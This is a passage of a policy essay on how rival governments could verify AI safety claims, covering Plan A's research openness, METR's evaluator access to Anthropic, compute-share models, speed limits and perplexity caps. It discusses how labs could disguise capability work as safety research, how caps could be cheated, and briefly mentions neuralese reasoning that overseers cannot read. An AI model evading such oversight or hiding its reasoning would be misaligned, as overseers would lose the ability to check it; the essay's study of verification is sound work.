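| Whistleblowers and interviews | Fairly quick to set up, but too unreliable to support an agreement alone | Little preparation needed; effectiveness unclear | Under 1 year |
| Devices added to existing data centres | Perhaps only several months | Not secure without substantial research; no date | 2–5 years for the main design |
| Security features inside chips | Several years for new features | Could reveal the most, but severe security problems | 1–4 years for secure processing of secret data |
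| Confidential checks of code and data | About 1 year for a few data centres, 1–3 years for wider use | AI reviewers may become feasible; date unclear | 1–4 years for review by AI |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their estimates, which assume as much political determination as the United States showed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Harack and colleagues conclude that governments cannot yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. The agreement between the reports is less impressive because they share contributors. Scher is one of the Oxford report's many authors, and Miles Brundage contributed to both the Oxford and RAND reports.

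Inspectors can check a laboratory's records by repeating a sample of the work and comparing the results, but the same model can give slightly different results each time. A paper that MIRI released in June 2026 found that these differences come from rounding, which software can predict and reproduce exactly. Inspectors could therefore demand an exact match. In April, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested whether programs could recognise disguised training. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test two months later.

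Ansari still finds that the methods most needed for a treaty are the least developed. Meters built into chips to count their calculations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to become common enough. If work began in January 2027, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and early 2035. A one-year crash programme starting then could cover a few important data centres by January 2028, two months before OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

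## Would opening the research to rivals settle the matter?

Chip readings and test scores reveal little about why a laboratory ran an experiment, so some people have proposed letting rivals see the research itself. Full openness would make covers and diversions much harder to hide, but it would also give rivals any useful methods the research produced. So far, companies have instead shown selected evidence to selected outsiders, and a foreign government might not trust the selection or the outsiders.

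### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

The AI Futures Project published the most detailed proposal for openness in July 2026, in a scenario called AI 2040: Plan A. It describes year by year what the group thinks the United States should do about AI, and assumes that other countries will follow their own interests. Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the text, summarises it in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

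The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones and move them to data centres that both governments could audit. AI development would continue under a shared limit on capability, which both countries would raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s, when AI systems were about as capable as the most gifted people, the two countries would pause development and use those systems to work on alignment.

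Neither government would have to trust the other. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Alexander thinks China might accept because it shares some of the same fears and, being behind, would benefit from an enforced tie. The United States would be giving up more because it is ahead.

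A supplement to the plan compares four levels of openness. Its table estimates, in percentages, how much algorithmic progress (better methods rather than more chips) would leak to secret projects.

| Option | What a rival could see | Estimated leak | New training allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, experiments and documents, which the public could see too | 67% | Yes |
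| Filtered transparency | Its auditors could watch the research on site; others would get reports that both governments had approved | 47% | Yes |
| Algorithmic security | Its auditors could watch, but could not leave the site or send information out | 14% | Yes |
| No large-scale research | Declarations of chips and physical inspections | None, because there would be no new methods | No |

The leak under total transparency is below 100 percent because some progress consists of large training datasets, which would stay inside. Under filtered transparency, researchers would go home remembering methods. Algorithmic security would prevent this by keeping everybody on site, but a government would then have to accept its auditors' conclusions while seeing hardly any of the evidence. The authors, who are not security experts, call the three figures very rough and would like experts to produce better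 ones.

Gan's square-root rule gives a rough estimate of how much a leak could help a secret project. A project with 1.5 percent of a country's chips would do research at about $\sqrt{1.5/98.5} \approx 0.12$ times the speed of the declared programme. If 67 percent of the declared programme's progress leaked to it, the project would gain more than five times as much from the leak as from its own work. With a leak of 14 percent, it would gain about the same amount from each. This estimate ignores any overlap between the leaked progress and the project's own, and the project might not have enough chips to use every method it obtained.

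### How total transparency would handle code, logs and models

The authors prefer total research transparency. Companies would still own their research data centres, but auditors and monitoring devices from both governments would make sure that the companies recorded all their work there. The records would go into three databases:

- A closed database would hold the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), their internal states, some training data and some training settings. Nobody could look at these directly, including the company's own staff.
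- An open internal database would hold everything else, such as code, prompts and the AI agents' written reasoning. Researchers on site could read it, and anyone outside could request material from it.
- A public database would hold a copy of everything that entered or left the data centre, with a log of what the researchers did there.

Members of the public could also buy computing time inside the data centre. They could run experiments on unfinished models, or pay an AI system to search the internal records and write a report.

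To protect the weights, the data centre would send out only about one megabyte of data per second, and users would bid for a share of it. Stealing a 10-terabyte model (an invented size) would take about 116 days, even if the thief had the whole connection. If the thief could use only 1 percent of it without attracting attention, the theft would take almost 32 years. At full speed, ten megabytes of code could be stolen in ten seconds. By design, the limit would therefore protect trained models but do almost nothing to protect the methods used to train them.

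Under this system, the suspicious rival in the earlier example could read the instructions given to the government's alignment agents and see within hours if somebody changed them. If a method for reducing sycophancy also seemed to improve a model's maths, the rival could buy computing time and measure the effect itself. A government that wanted to disguise capability research as safety research would have to keep up a false record without knowing who might examine it or what analysis they would run, which would probably be harder than fooling a few overworked auditors.

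### The evidence can hand over the capability

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between checking and exposure is at its worst when the best evidence for a safety claim is a complete description of the method, as it often is. If the government released code and logs to prove that its agents had used self-distillation to make a model less sycophantic, the rival would also learn from them how to use the technique in its own capability research.

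Total transparency does not remove this problem. Its supporters accept the loss of secrecy and argue that it has its own benefits. The rival would receive the same methods at the same time, so spillover would no longer put it behind, and it would not need to know whether the government had meant the methods for safety or for capability.

The authors also expect openness to weaken the motive to race, since a company has less reason to hurry to develop a better method if its competitors will have it immediately. Their example is "neuralese", a design in which a model reasons in numbers that people cannot read, rather than in words. Many researchers think it would make AI less safe, but each company has a reason to explore it in case another does so first. If all research were open, every company could see that no other was working on neuralese, and any company that started would have to share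 whatever it gained.

This argument is plausible but probably too strong. The first company to use a method can sell a better model while the others are still training theirs. That company may also have more chips or better private data. Openness would do more to weaken the motive to race between two countries with similar resources than between a leader and a distant follower.

Gorbachev dismissed Reagan's offer to share missile defence partly because the sharing would have come years later, under another president. Under Plan A, sharing would begin when the research does, so either government would soon notice if the other stopped sharing.

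There are at least three other objections:

- People can already download some capable models and alter them. A newly published method might make those models dangerous, and nobody could take the method back. The authors' main safeguard is for the two governments to prevent the discovery of such methods in the first place, which requires them to recognise a dangerous line of research early.
- A company might avoid safety research that could embarrass it, such as tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, if it could not keep the results private. The authors acknowledge this risk of "safety theater". Openness could thus reduce the amount of genuine safety research while making the rest easier to check.
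- Leading companies would lose valuable secrets, and the US government would lose part of its lead over China. The authors expect both to resist.

### People would still have to judge the findings

Even with complete records, somebody must decide whether a gap in the chip records is an accounting error or a sign of a secret project, and whether a surprising result is harmless or a reason to threaten the other side. One critic of Plan A points out that the plan's own list of possible failures consists mostly of bad judgements. In these scenarios the monitoring works, but regulators defer to the companies, or leaders who want to go ahead underestimate the risk.

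The AI Futures Project tries to reduce this danger by having many people study the same records. Academics, competing companies and private citizens could all publish their conclusions, so an official who ignored a serious warning would have to do it in public. This should help with mistakes that experts can demonstrate. It would help less with questions that have no agreed answer, such as how much capability gain is acceptable from an alignment method. On such questions, American and Chinese analysts could read the same log and each find support for what their government already feared.

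The critic suggests that decision-makers commit in advance to telling the truth, taking responsibility and repairing the harm they cause. This would do little to reassure a suspicious rival, because a dishonest government could make the same promise.

### What companies let outsiders ask and publish

No leading company has opened its research nearly this far. Several have given access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

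A METR employee has since explained how little freedom the evaluators had. They had to show in advance that each question was obviously connected to the risk of misaligned AI. They could ask whether a model reasoned in neuralese, and all four companies said that theirs did not. But the evaluators could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, although the answer might have revealed problems that nobody had thought to ask about. A friend of the employee compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. Lawyers and communications staff also reviewed the replies.

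For months, only a few people at METR could see or discuss the companies' answers, because the companies had not yet decided what to redact. Other experts, once METR could consult them, raised many points the small group had missed. Yet METR reports that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. In this case, the limits on what METR could ask seem to have mattered more than those on what it could publish.

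After reviewing an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR also acknowledged that it had assumed good faith on many points and that a company determined to deceive it could have done so. A foreign rival would worry about that kind of deception.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk about verifying companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but they could check the reasoning and see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies that host them.

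Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August 2026 risk report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have blocked their review or cut any part of it, but it made no redactions.

METR had much wider access for the other review, which concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

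Outsiders could see some of the difference. Anthropic's public report had put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

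Two reviews under different terms cannot establish a general rule. Still, the public saw least about the subject closest to capability research, which is also the subject a rival would care about most. Even full access did not settle everything. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

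Dario Amodei wants evaluators to have much better access. In September 2026 he wrote that Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that even a long report may be incomplete. Amodei proposed placing a team of outsiders in each company, with continuing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and study both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

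Anthropic began embedding evaluators voluntarily. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that by October six METR employees had desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. The company could still require them to redact some findings. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement, alongside risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI development.

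Unlike someone who sends a questionnaire, an evaluator with this access could follow up an odd answer, talk to researchers informally and notice when a team's work did not match its description. Evaluators given this access at OpenAI in 2023 could probably have found out within months that the Superalignment researchers were not getting their chips.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to release. A rival trying to check how a government divides its largest cluster would need this kind of information. Independent evaluators could see the evidence and publish a conclusion, but the rival would have to trust them.

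Other companies have made a weaker promise. Those that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged, according to Anthropic, to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. An auditor who visits periodically may see much less than an evaluator who works in the building. The pledge's value will depend largely on what the companies let auditors examine and whether outsiders can read the results.

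### Would a rival trust the other side's evaluator?

Even some Americans doubt that a company's chosen evaluator can hold it to account. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to the industry, and has only powers that Anthropic could withdraw. A bank supervisor, by contrast, has powers set by law. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

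Gyges goes further and writes that the proposal looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR later told the public about Anthropic's redactions and disagreed with the company about the warning threshold, which counts against this. But the complaint about powers remains fair as long as the arrangement is voluntary.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes some protection against friendly evaluators. Every frontier developer would have to engage a qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the evaluator could have no financial ties to the developer, and a system of ratings and assignments would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.

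None of this would do much to reassure the Chinese government, because METR is an American organisation working in an American company under rules that American officials could change. Even if METR were completely honest, it might be unable to report something the US government had classified. An evaluator searching for signs of misaligned AI also might not check whether an alignment team was secretly doing capability research.

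The choice of evaluator could change the rival's decision in the earlier calculation. The rival began with a 30 percent suspicion that the alignment programme was a cover, and would act unless this fell to 10 percent. Suppose that a sincere programme has a 95 percent chance of a clean report. If the rival thinks a false programme has a 50 percent chance of getting one too, by fooling or pressuring the evaluator, a clean report lowers its suspicion only to about 18 percent. If both governments had chosen the evaluator and the rival thought a false programme had only a 20 percent chance, its suspicion would fall to about 8 percent and it would hold back. These chances are invented, but the difference between the two results comes entirely from how likely the rival thinks a false programme is to pass.

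A rival would trust its own people most. But a Chinese team with an employee's access to an American laboratory could learn its best methods, which is what the laboratory most wants to prevent. Filtered transparency would admit auditors from both countries and accept that some of those methods would leak. A neutral country might provide the evaluators as a compromise, if it had enough experts and both governments trusted it not to pass the methods on.

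An honest evaluation could also make a rival more afraid. METR's finding that AI had roughly doubled the speed of some research at Anthropic would give China a reason to hurry, even if the company's intentions were good.

### Safety research that rivals could share

Rivals could also work on some safety problems together, so that each side's own scientists see the research firsthand. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas where governments or researchers have proposed this. They considered whether joint work would advance frontier AI capabilities, help the rival more than the country sharing its knowledge, expose other secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm. The table gives their ratings of the risk.

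| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Research infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations of AI systems | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

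Protocols are the safest work to open to rivals because they need little new knowledge. Rivals could agree on how to protect a model's weights, for instance, without revealing their own defences. The United States and China both took part in the first international scientific report on AI safety, which is similar work. But governments sometimes use international standards to favour their own industries.

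Evaluations are riskier to share because a tester has to bring out a model's full ability, and the techniques for this can be useful outside testing. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. Tests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks can also reveal secrets unrelated to AI.

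Infrastructure includes general research software and, more ambitiously, an international computing cluster for safety research. In the earlier example, the government could move some of its alignment work to such a cluster. The rival's scientists would then see what the work was for, but they would also see its methods, and either country might misuse the chips. Large joint projects can also be slow. ITER, an international fusion reactor project that includes several rival powers, was nine years behind schedule when Bucknall and colleagues wrote.

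Verification research is well suited to sharing with rivals mainly because it checks claims about AI systems rather than improving the systems. The two sides can also agree in advance on what a method may reveal. The Open Skies Treaty did this for military observation flights by allowing only certified sensors with a fixed resolution and letting the observed country inspect the aircraft beforehand.

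Developing the methods together would also show each country's engineers how the equipment works, giving them less reason to suspect a trick. But a partner could still hide a flaw in the design that later let it fake compliance, and work on devices for AI chips might expose details of the chips. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying people to find flaws, and note that some proposed devices do not depend on the details of a particular chip.

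Their ratings cover only the risks of cooperation, not its usefulness. The ratings also leave out most of the work in a large alignment programme. Preference training is their own example of safety research that improves capability, and they do not propose sharing it. Joint work on verification would therefore make the government's 30 percent share no easier to interpret, at least until the methods were ready.

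Rivals have cooperated in this way before. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because both countries were safer if neither had an accident. Later in the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests, which helped their governments reach arms control agreements. Neither project required either country to show the other how to build better nuclear weapons.

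## Can agreed limits remove the need to prove purpose?

Agreed limits can remove much of the need to prove purpose if they cover something an inspector can measure, such as the size of a training run. But most of the limits proposed in 2025 and 2026 either restrict capability research by name or exempt safety research, so somebody still has to tell the two apart.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes three things developers need to build advanced AI safely: progress on safety, the ability to judge risk, and the ability to hold capability back when necessary. A government that calls its programme alignment research is making a claim about progress on safety. A limit restricts capability, so a rival could in principle check compliance without knowing whether the alignment research was sincere.

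### Five kinds of limit

- **A halt.** Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would not. It would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could go on using existing AI.
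- **A company's own pause.** Irving describes two versions. A company could stop only its frontier training runs, or it could also stop small experiments aimed at capability.
- **A speed limit on automated research.** In September 2026 Amodei called for limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress". In November he proposed a legal waiting period before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
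- **Minimum compute shares.** The AI Futures Project wants laboratories to reserve minimum shares of their compute for customers and for transparent safety research, as Gan summarises the proposal. It would also limit which models they could use for research and set a monthly ceiling on risk.
- **A cap on measured capability.** Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests that developers agree on limits based partly on how well their models predict text. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

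| Limit | Does it need a line between safety and capability? | Who would draw the line | What a false safety label could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Not for large training runs; in effect yes for banned research | The coalition's technical body | Permission for small experiments that advance capability |
| Company's own pause | Only if it covers small experiments | The company | Continued capability research during the pause |
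| Speed limit | Yes, if safety research is exempt | The company for now, a regulator under a law | Early use of the newest model |
| Minimum shares | Yes for the safety share, no for the customer share | Whoever audits the shares | Up to the whole safety share |
| Capability cap | No | Nobody, but each laboratory measures its own score | Nothing |

### What a training threshold can settle

A limit on the size of training runs applies equally to a run meant to make a model more honest and a run meant to make it better at maths. Inspectors would have to estimate how many operations each run used, which is much easier than judging why the laboratory wanted the model. Scher and colleagues propose a low maximum because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, four times that maximum.

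But the thresholds would leave most small experiments alone, whatever their purpose. In the 2026 study of automated alignment researchers, each method trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. At roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second, which is close to that chip's top speed for this kind of work, one experiment would use

$$1{,}800 \times 10^{15} = 1.8 \times 10^{18}$$

operations. That is less than a five-thousandth of the amount that would trigger monitoring. All 1,601 methods together would have stayed below it. A capability team could run just as many experiments of the same size, and Barnett's estimates suggest that such experiments can produce important new methods.

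The ban on dangerous research is meant to close this gap. Under the proposal, research is dangerous because of what it could lead to, so a rival would not have to work out anyone's motives. If an alignment team invented a training method that also moved AI towards superintelligence, the ban would apply to the method even if the whole team was sincere.

The two sides would still have to agree on the consequences of general-purpose methods such as self-distillation, which can be just as hard to judge as purpose. Scher and colleagues want the research ban to be narrow, which requires many such judgements. A ban on all new training methods would be simple to apply, but it would also stop much of alignment research.

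The thresholds would also need regular revision, because better methods let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations. The United States and China would be the first members of the council governing the agreement, so they would have to agree on each change. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their proposal was technically capable of preventing superintelligence if governments adopted it then. They warned that advances in AI could make it less effective and that the political will to adopt it did not exist.

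### Exemptions bring the line back

Anthropic has already adopted a shorter version of Amodei's speed limit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The technology commentator Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that safety and security teams can use the new model during the wait, and that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

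The exemption makes sense for an honest company, which needs to find a new model's flaws quickly. But it is safe only if whoever enforces the limit can tell safety research from capability research. For example, if Anthropic gave its new model to automated alignment researchers, they could spend the 14 days inventing training methods, some of which might improve the next model's capabilities.

The longer the wait, the more a dishonest company would gain from the exemption by calling its capability work safety research. Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 120 days (an invented figure). A 14-day wait would keep capability teams from using the newest model about 12 percent of the time, and a 60- to 90-day wait would do so 50 to 75 percent of the time. The longer wait would slow an honest company much more, which would make a dishonest company's advantage much greater.

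A rule about the model's role could avoid some of the difficulty of proving purpose. During the wait, researchers could test the new model and study its internals, but could not use it to plan experiments or write training code. Inspectors could check compliance from the model's instructions without asking what an experiment was for. The rule would have allowed the experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, because the weaker model was doing the research, but it would have delayed research that needed the stronger model to do that work.

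Irving's proposal involves a similar choice. If a company stops only its frontier training runs, outsiders don't need to judge the purpose of the remaining work, but the company can keep developing methods in small experiments. If the pause also covers small capability experiments, the company has to decide which experiments count. Irving would let the company follow the boundaries of its existing teams and projects at first, then refine the definition with other companies and countries.

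That is a reasonable way to start a pause. But a rival would learn little from knowing that a project belonged to the alignment team, especially if many capability researchers had just joined it, as Irving intends.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. Amodei's November proposals partly answer this objection. According to Parekh, they would let the government or licensed outside testers block a model's release or even its training inside the company. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that a model could also be blocked if it reached a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. A regulator would then set the limit, which might satisfy critics in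 the United States, but China would still be relying on an American judgement.

### Gan's model of compute allocation

Minimum compute shares depend on the line more than any other proposal, because they require a laboratory to do a certain amount of safety research. Gan's 2026 model asks where the compute for it should come from. The model begins with a laboratory that gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The pace of capability research is

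$$\text{pace} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{1/2}$$

Here $K$ is the laboratory's total compute, $x$ is the share that goes to capability research, and $\phi(F)$ is the research productivity of a model with capability $F$. Because the pace of capability research is proportional to the square root of $x$, halving $x$ reduces that pace to about 71 percent of what it was.

The model's main scenario starts when AI systems can automate coding and ends when they outperform top experts. Over that period, total compute doubles every six months and the systems become ten times as productive at research. This takes 18 months at the original shares. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI on this path, a figure that comes from the AI Futures Project's judgements about risk, not from measurement.

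Some of the danger builds up each month a capable model is in use, and some comes with each increase in capability. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger. Slowing capability research gives that knowledge more time to accumulate, but it also means each dangerous model stays in use longer.

A regulator can take extra compute for safety from the compute that serves customers or from capability research. The regulator must not reduce the service customers receive during the 18 months by more than 11.5 percent of what they would otherwise have received, or delay any capability by more than a year.

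Gan's main result is that the better source of safety compute depends on what happens to the chips when capability research is finished. If customers can immediately use most of them, any delay is a large loss to customers, who wait longer for both the better models and the extra chips. Taking the safety compute from customers then does less harm. In the main scenario, the threshold is a customer share of 63.5 percent after completion. Below that, capability research should give up some compute too.

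With the 11.5 percent limit, taking safety compute from customers and using much of it early reduces the assumed chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research was less than one percentage point better. But for a laboratory that already devotes more than about 64 percent of its compute to research, capability research is the better source of safety compute. This would apply to one frontier laboratory Gan cites, whose 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

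Gan also asks whether a regulator could safely fix the shares before knowing how well safety research works. Among the rules tested, doing so has little disadvantage if safety research does not advance capability. If it does, a rule may cost more or less than the regulator expected, and learning how much safety research advances capability changes which shares the regulator can afford.

A small calculation with the square-root rule shows why. Suppose that a regulator moves 15 points of compute from capability to safety research, so that capability falls from 50 to 35 percent and safety rises from 5 to 20 percent. Without spillover, capability research slows by about 16 percent. If each unit of safety compute advances capability a third as much as a unit of capability compute, it slows by only about 10 percent:

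$$\sqrt{\frac{35 + 20/3}{50 + 5/3}} \approx 0.90$$

If the regulator took the 15 points from customers instead, the same spillover would make capability research about 5 percent faster.

### A laboratory mislabels its safety share

Gan models spillover but not the difficulty of telling the two kinds of research apart. The following example applies the square-root rule to that difficulty, with invented shares. A laboratory declares that 25 percent of its compute goes to capability research, 30 percent to safety research and the other 45 percent to customers. If a fraction $m$ of the safety share is really capability research, the laboratory's pace, compared with the pace it declared, is

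$$\sqrt{\frac{25 + 30m}{25}}$$

If all of the declared safety research is really capability research, capability research would go faster by a factor of $\sqrt{55/25} \approx 1.48$, and with total compute held constant, the laboratory would do a year's worth at the declared rate in about eight months. If half of it is, the factor is about 1.26.

The comparison with Gan's original laboratory would worry a rival even more. A laboratory that declared 25 percent of its compute for capability research would appear to have slowed to 71 percent of the original pace. If it actually used 55 percent, it would be about 5 percent faster than a laboratory that had promised nothing.

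These figures assume that the pace of research grows with compute to the power of 1/2. The full deception would multiply the pace by 1.27 if the power were 0.3, and by 1.88 if it were 0.8.

A legal minimum for safety research would not prevent this lie, and would give a laboratory a reason to tell it. The AI Futures Project's requirement that the safety research be transparent is therefore essential. That transparency would bring the same benefits and leaks as Plan A's openness. The minimum share for customers could also help. If customers must receive 45 percent, research of all kinds can receive at most 55 percent, whatever the laboratory calls it. Raising the customers' minimum to 60 percent would leave at most 40 percent for research. A laboratory that declared 25 percent for capability and 15 percent for safety could then multiply its pace by at most $\sqrt{40/25} \approx 1.26$ by lying.

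Inspectors could check the customer share without judging the purpose of any experiment. They would have to verify that the answers went to customers and not to the laboratory's own research agents, but outside customers could help confirm this.

This gives a suspicious rival a reason to disagree with Gan's baseline answer about where the compute for safety research should come from. Suppose again that the original laboratory adds 15 points to its safety share. If the points come from customers, total research rises from 55 to 70 percent, and the highest possible pace rises to $\sqrt{70/50} \approx 1.18$ times the original. If they come from capability research, total research stays at 55 percent and the highest possible pace stays at about 1.05. Taking compute from customers may be the more efficient way to make AI safer if everyone is honest, but it also makes a lie about the purpose of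 the research more dangerous.

### The exchange over perplexity

A cap on measured capability avoids the problem of labels by limiting the result of research. Pachocki wants to base it mainly on perplexity. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss is the average of

$$-\log p$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Perplexity is the same measure in another form. If the logarithm is the natural one, it equals $e^{\text{loss}}$, and a perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely pieces. Lower scores are better.

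The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki admits that publishing such figures helps competitors see where OpenAI stands, but he considers shared safety measures more urgent.

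This measure can detect progress that counting chips or operations would miss. A secret improvement in pretraining would show up in the loss even if the laboratory had used no extra chips, whether a safety team or a capability team made it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers the measure to compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

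Anthropic's chief science officer responded within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but described several drawbacks. Each laboratory tests its models on its own private code, so the scores are not comparable. Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, including through reinforcement learning.

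The second omission can be large. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that Kaplan uses. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that a later model, o3, has roughly the same loss and scores 149. Kaplan fears that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories to scale up reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

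A perplexity cap would also push laboratories towards preference training and other later-stage methods, whose purpose outsiders find especially hard to judge. A laboratory would not need to disguise its capability research, since the cap would allow it. But if negotiators tried to close this gap with a second limit on reinforcement learning, they would have to decide whether to exempt alignment work.

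Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity improved 52 percent as fast as the capability of the best models, with a likely range of 35 to 75 percent. If closed models behaved the same way, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would, and laboratories might work harder on later training once a cap kept them from improving pretraining.

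Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a perplexity cap would do some good, but less than other ways of pacing AI. They worry that companies could cheat. For example, they note that somebody could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would be bad at predicting ordinary English, so it might stay within the limit. They still consider a perplexity cap harder to cheat than a rule that only requires a company to write a convincing safety case.

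OpenAI's proposal doesn't yet explain how a rival would check the score. OpenAI has tested its models on internal code since GPT-3.5, and The Rupture Brief found that a later essay by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman mentioned no outside verifier. A neutral data centre of the kind Harack and colleagues describe might help, if the rival could choose the test text after the laboratory had handed over its model. The rival would also need to know that the laboratory had not kept a stronger model elsewhere or deliberately made this one predict badly. So a cap would replace the question of purpose with difficult questions about measurement, but inspectors and engineers can make progress on those without knowing what anyone intended.

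### A pause as a signal

Some advocates value a pause partly as a signal to other countries. The AI Futures Project has argued that it would show China that the United States was serious about the danger. Amodei believes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that careful developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

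Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the last point without arguing for it. Mowshowitz also considers even Anthropic's best safety practices badly inadequate. Amodei's first reason also limits what China could conclude from a slowdown, since a company that intends to stay ahead of China may slow down only as far as its lead allows.

Still, Anthropic has made some sacrifices. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Parekh reports that it moved dozens of technical staff from capability to safety and security work and was moving over 100 more. Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If Anthropic lost six full weeks of progress, that would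 be 12 to 23 percent of such a lead. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, which Altman and Brockman say had "a real competitive cost".

A signal is convincing only if a deceiver would lose too much by copying it, and a delay in pretraining may not pass this test. A company could use the six weeks to improve its methods in small experiments, then make up part of the lost time by training a better model in January than it could have trained in November. Anthropic may not have done this, but a Chinese official watching its largest clusters could not tell whether it had.

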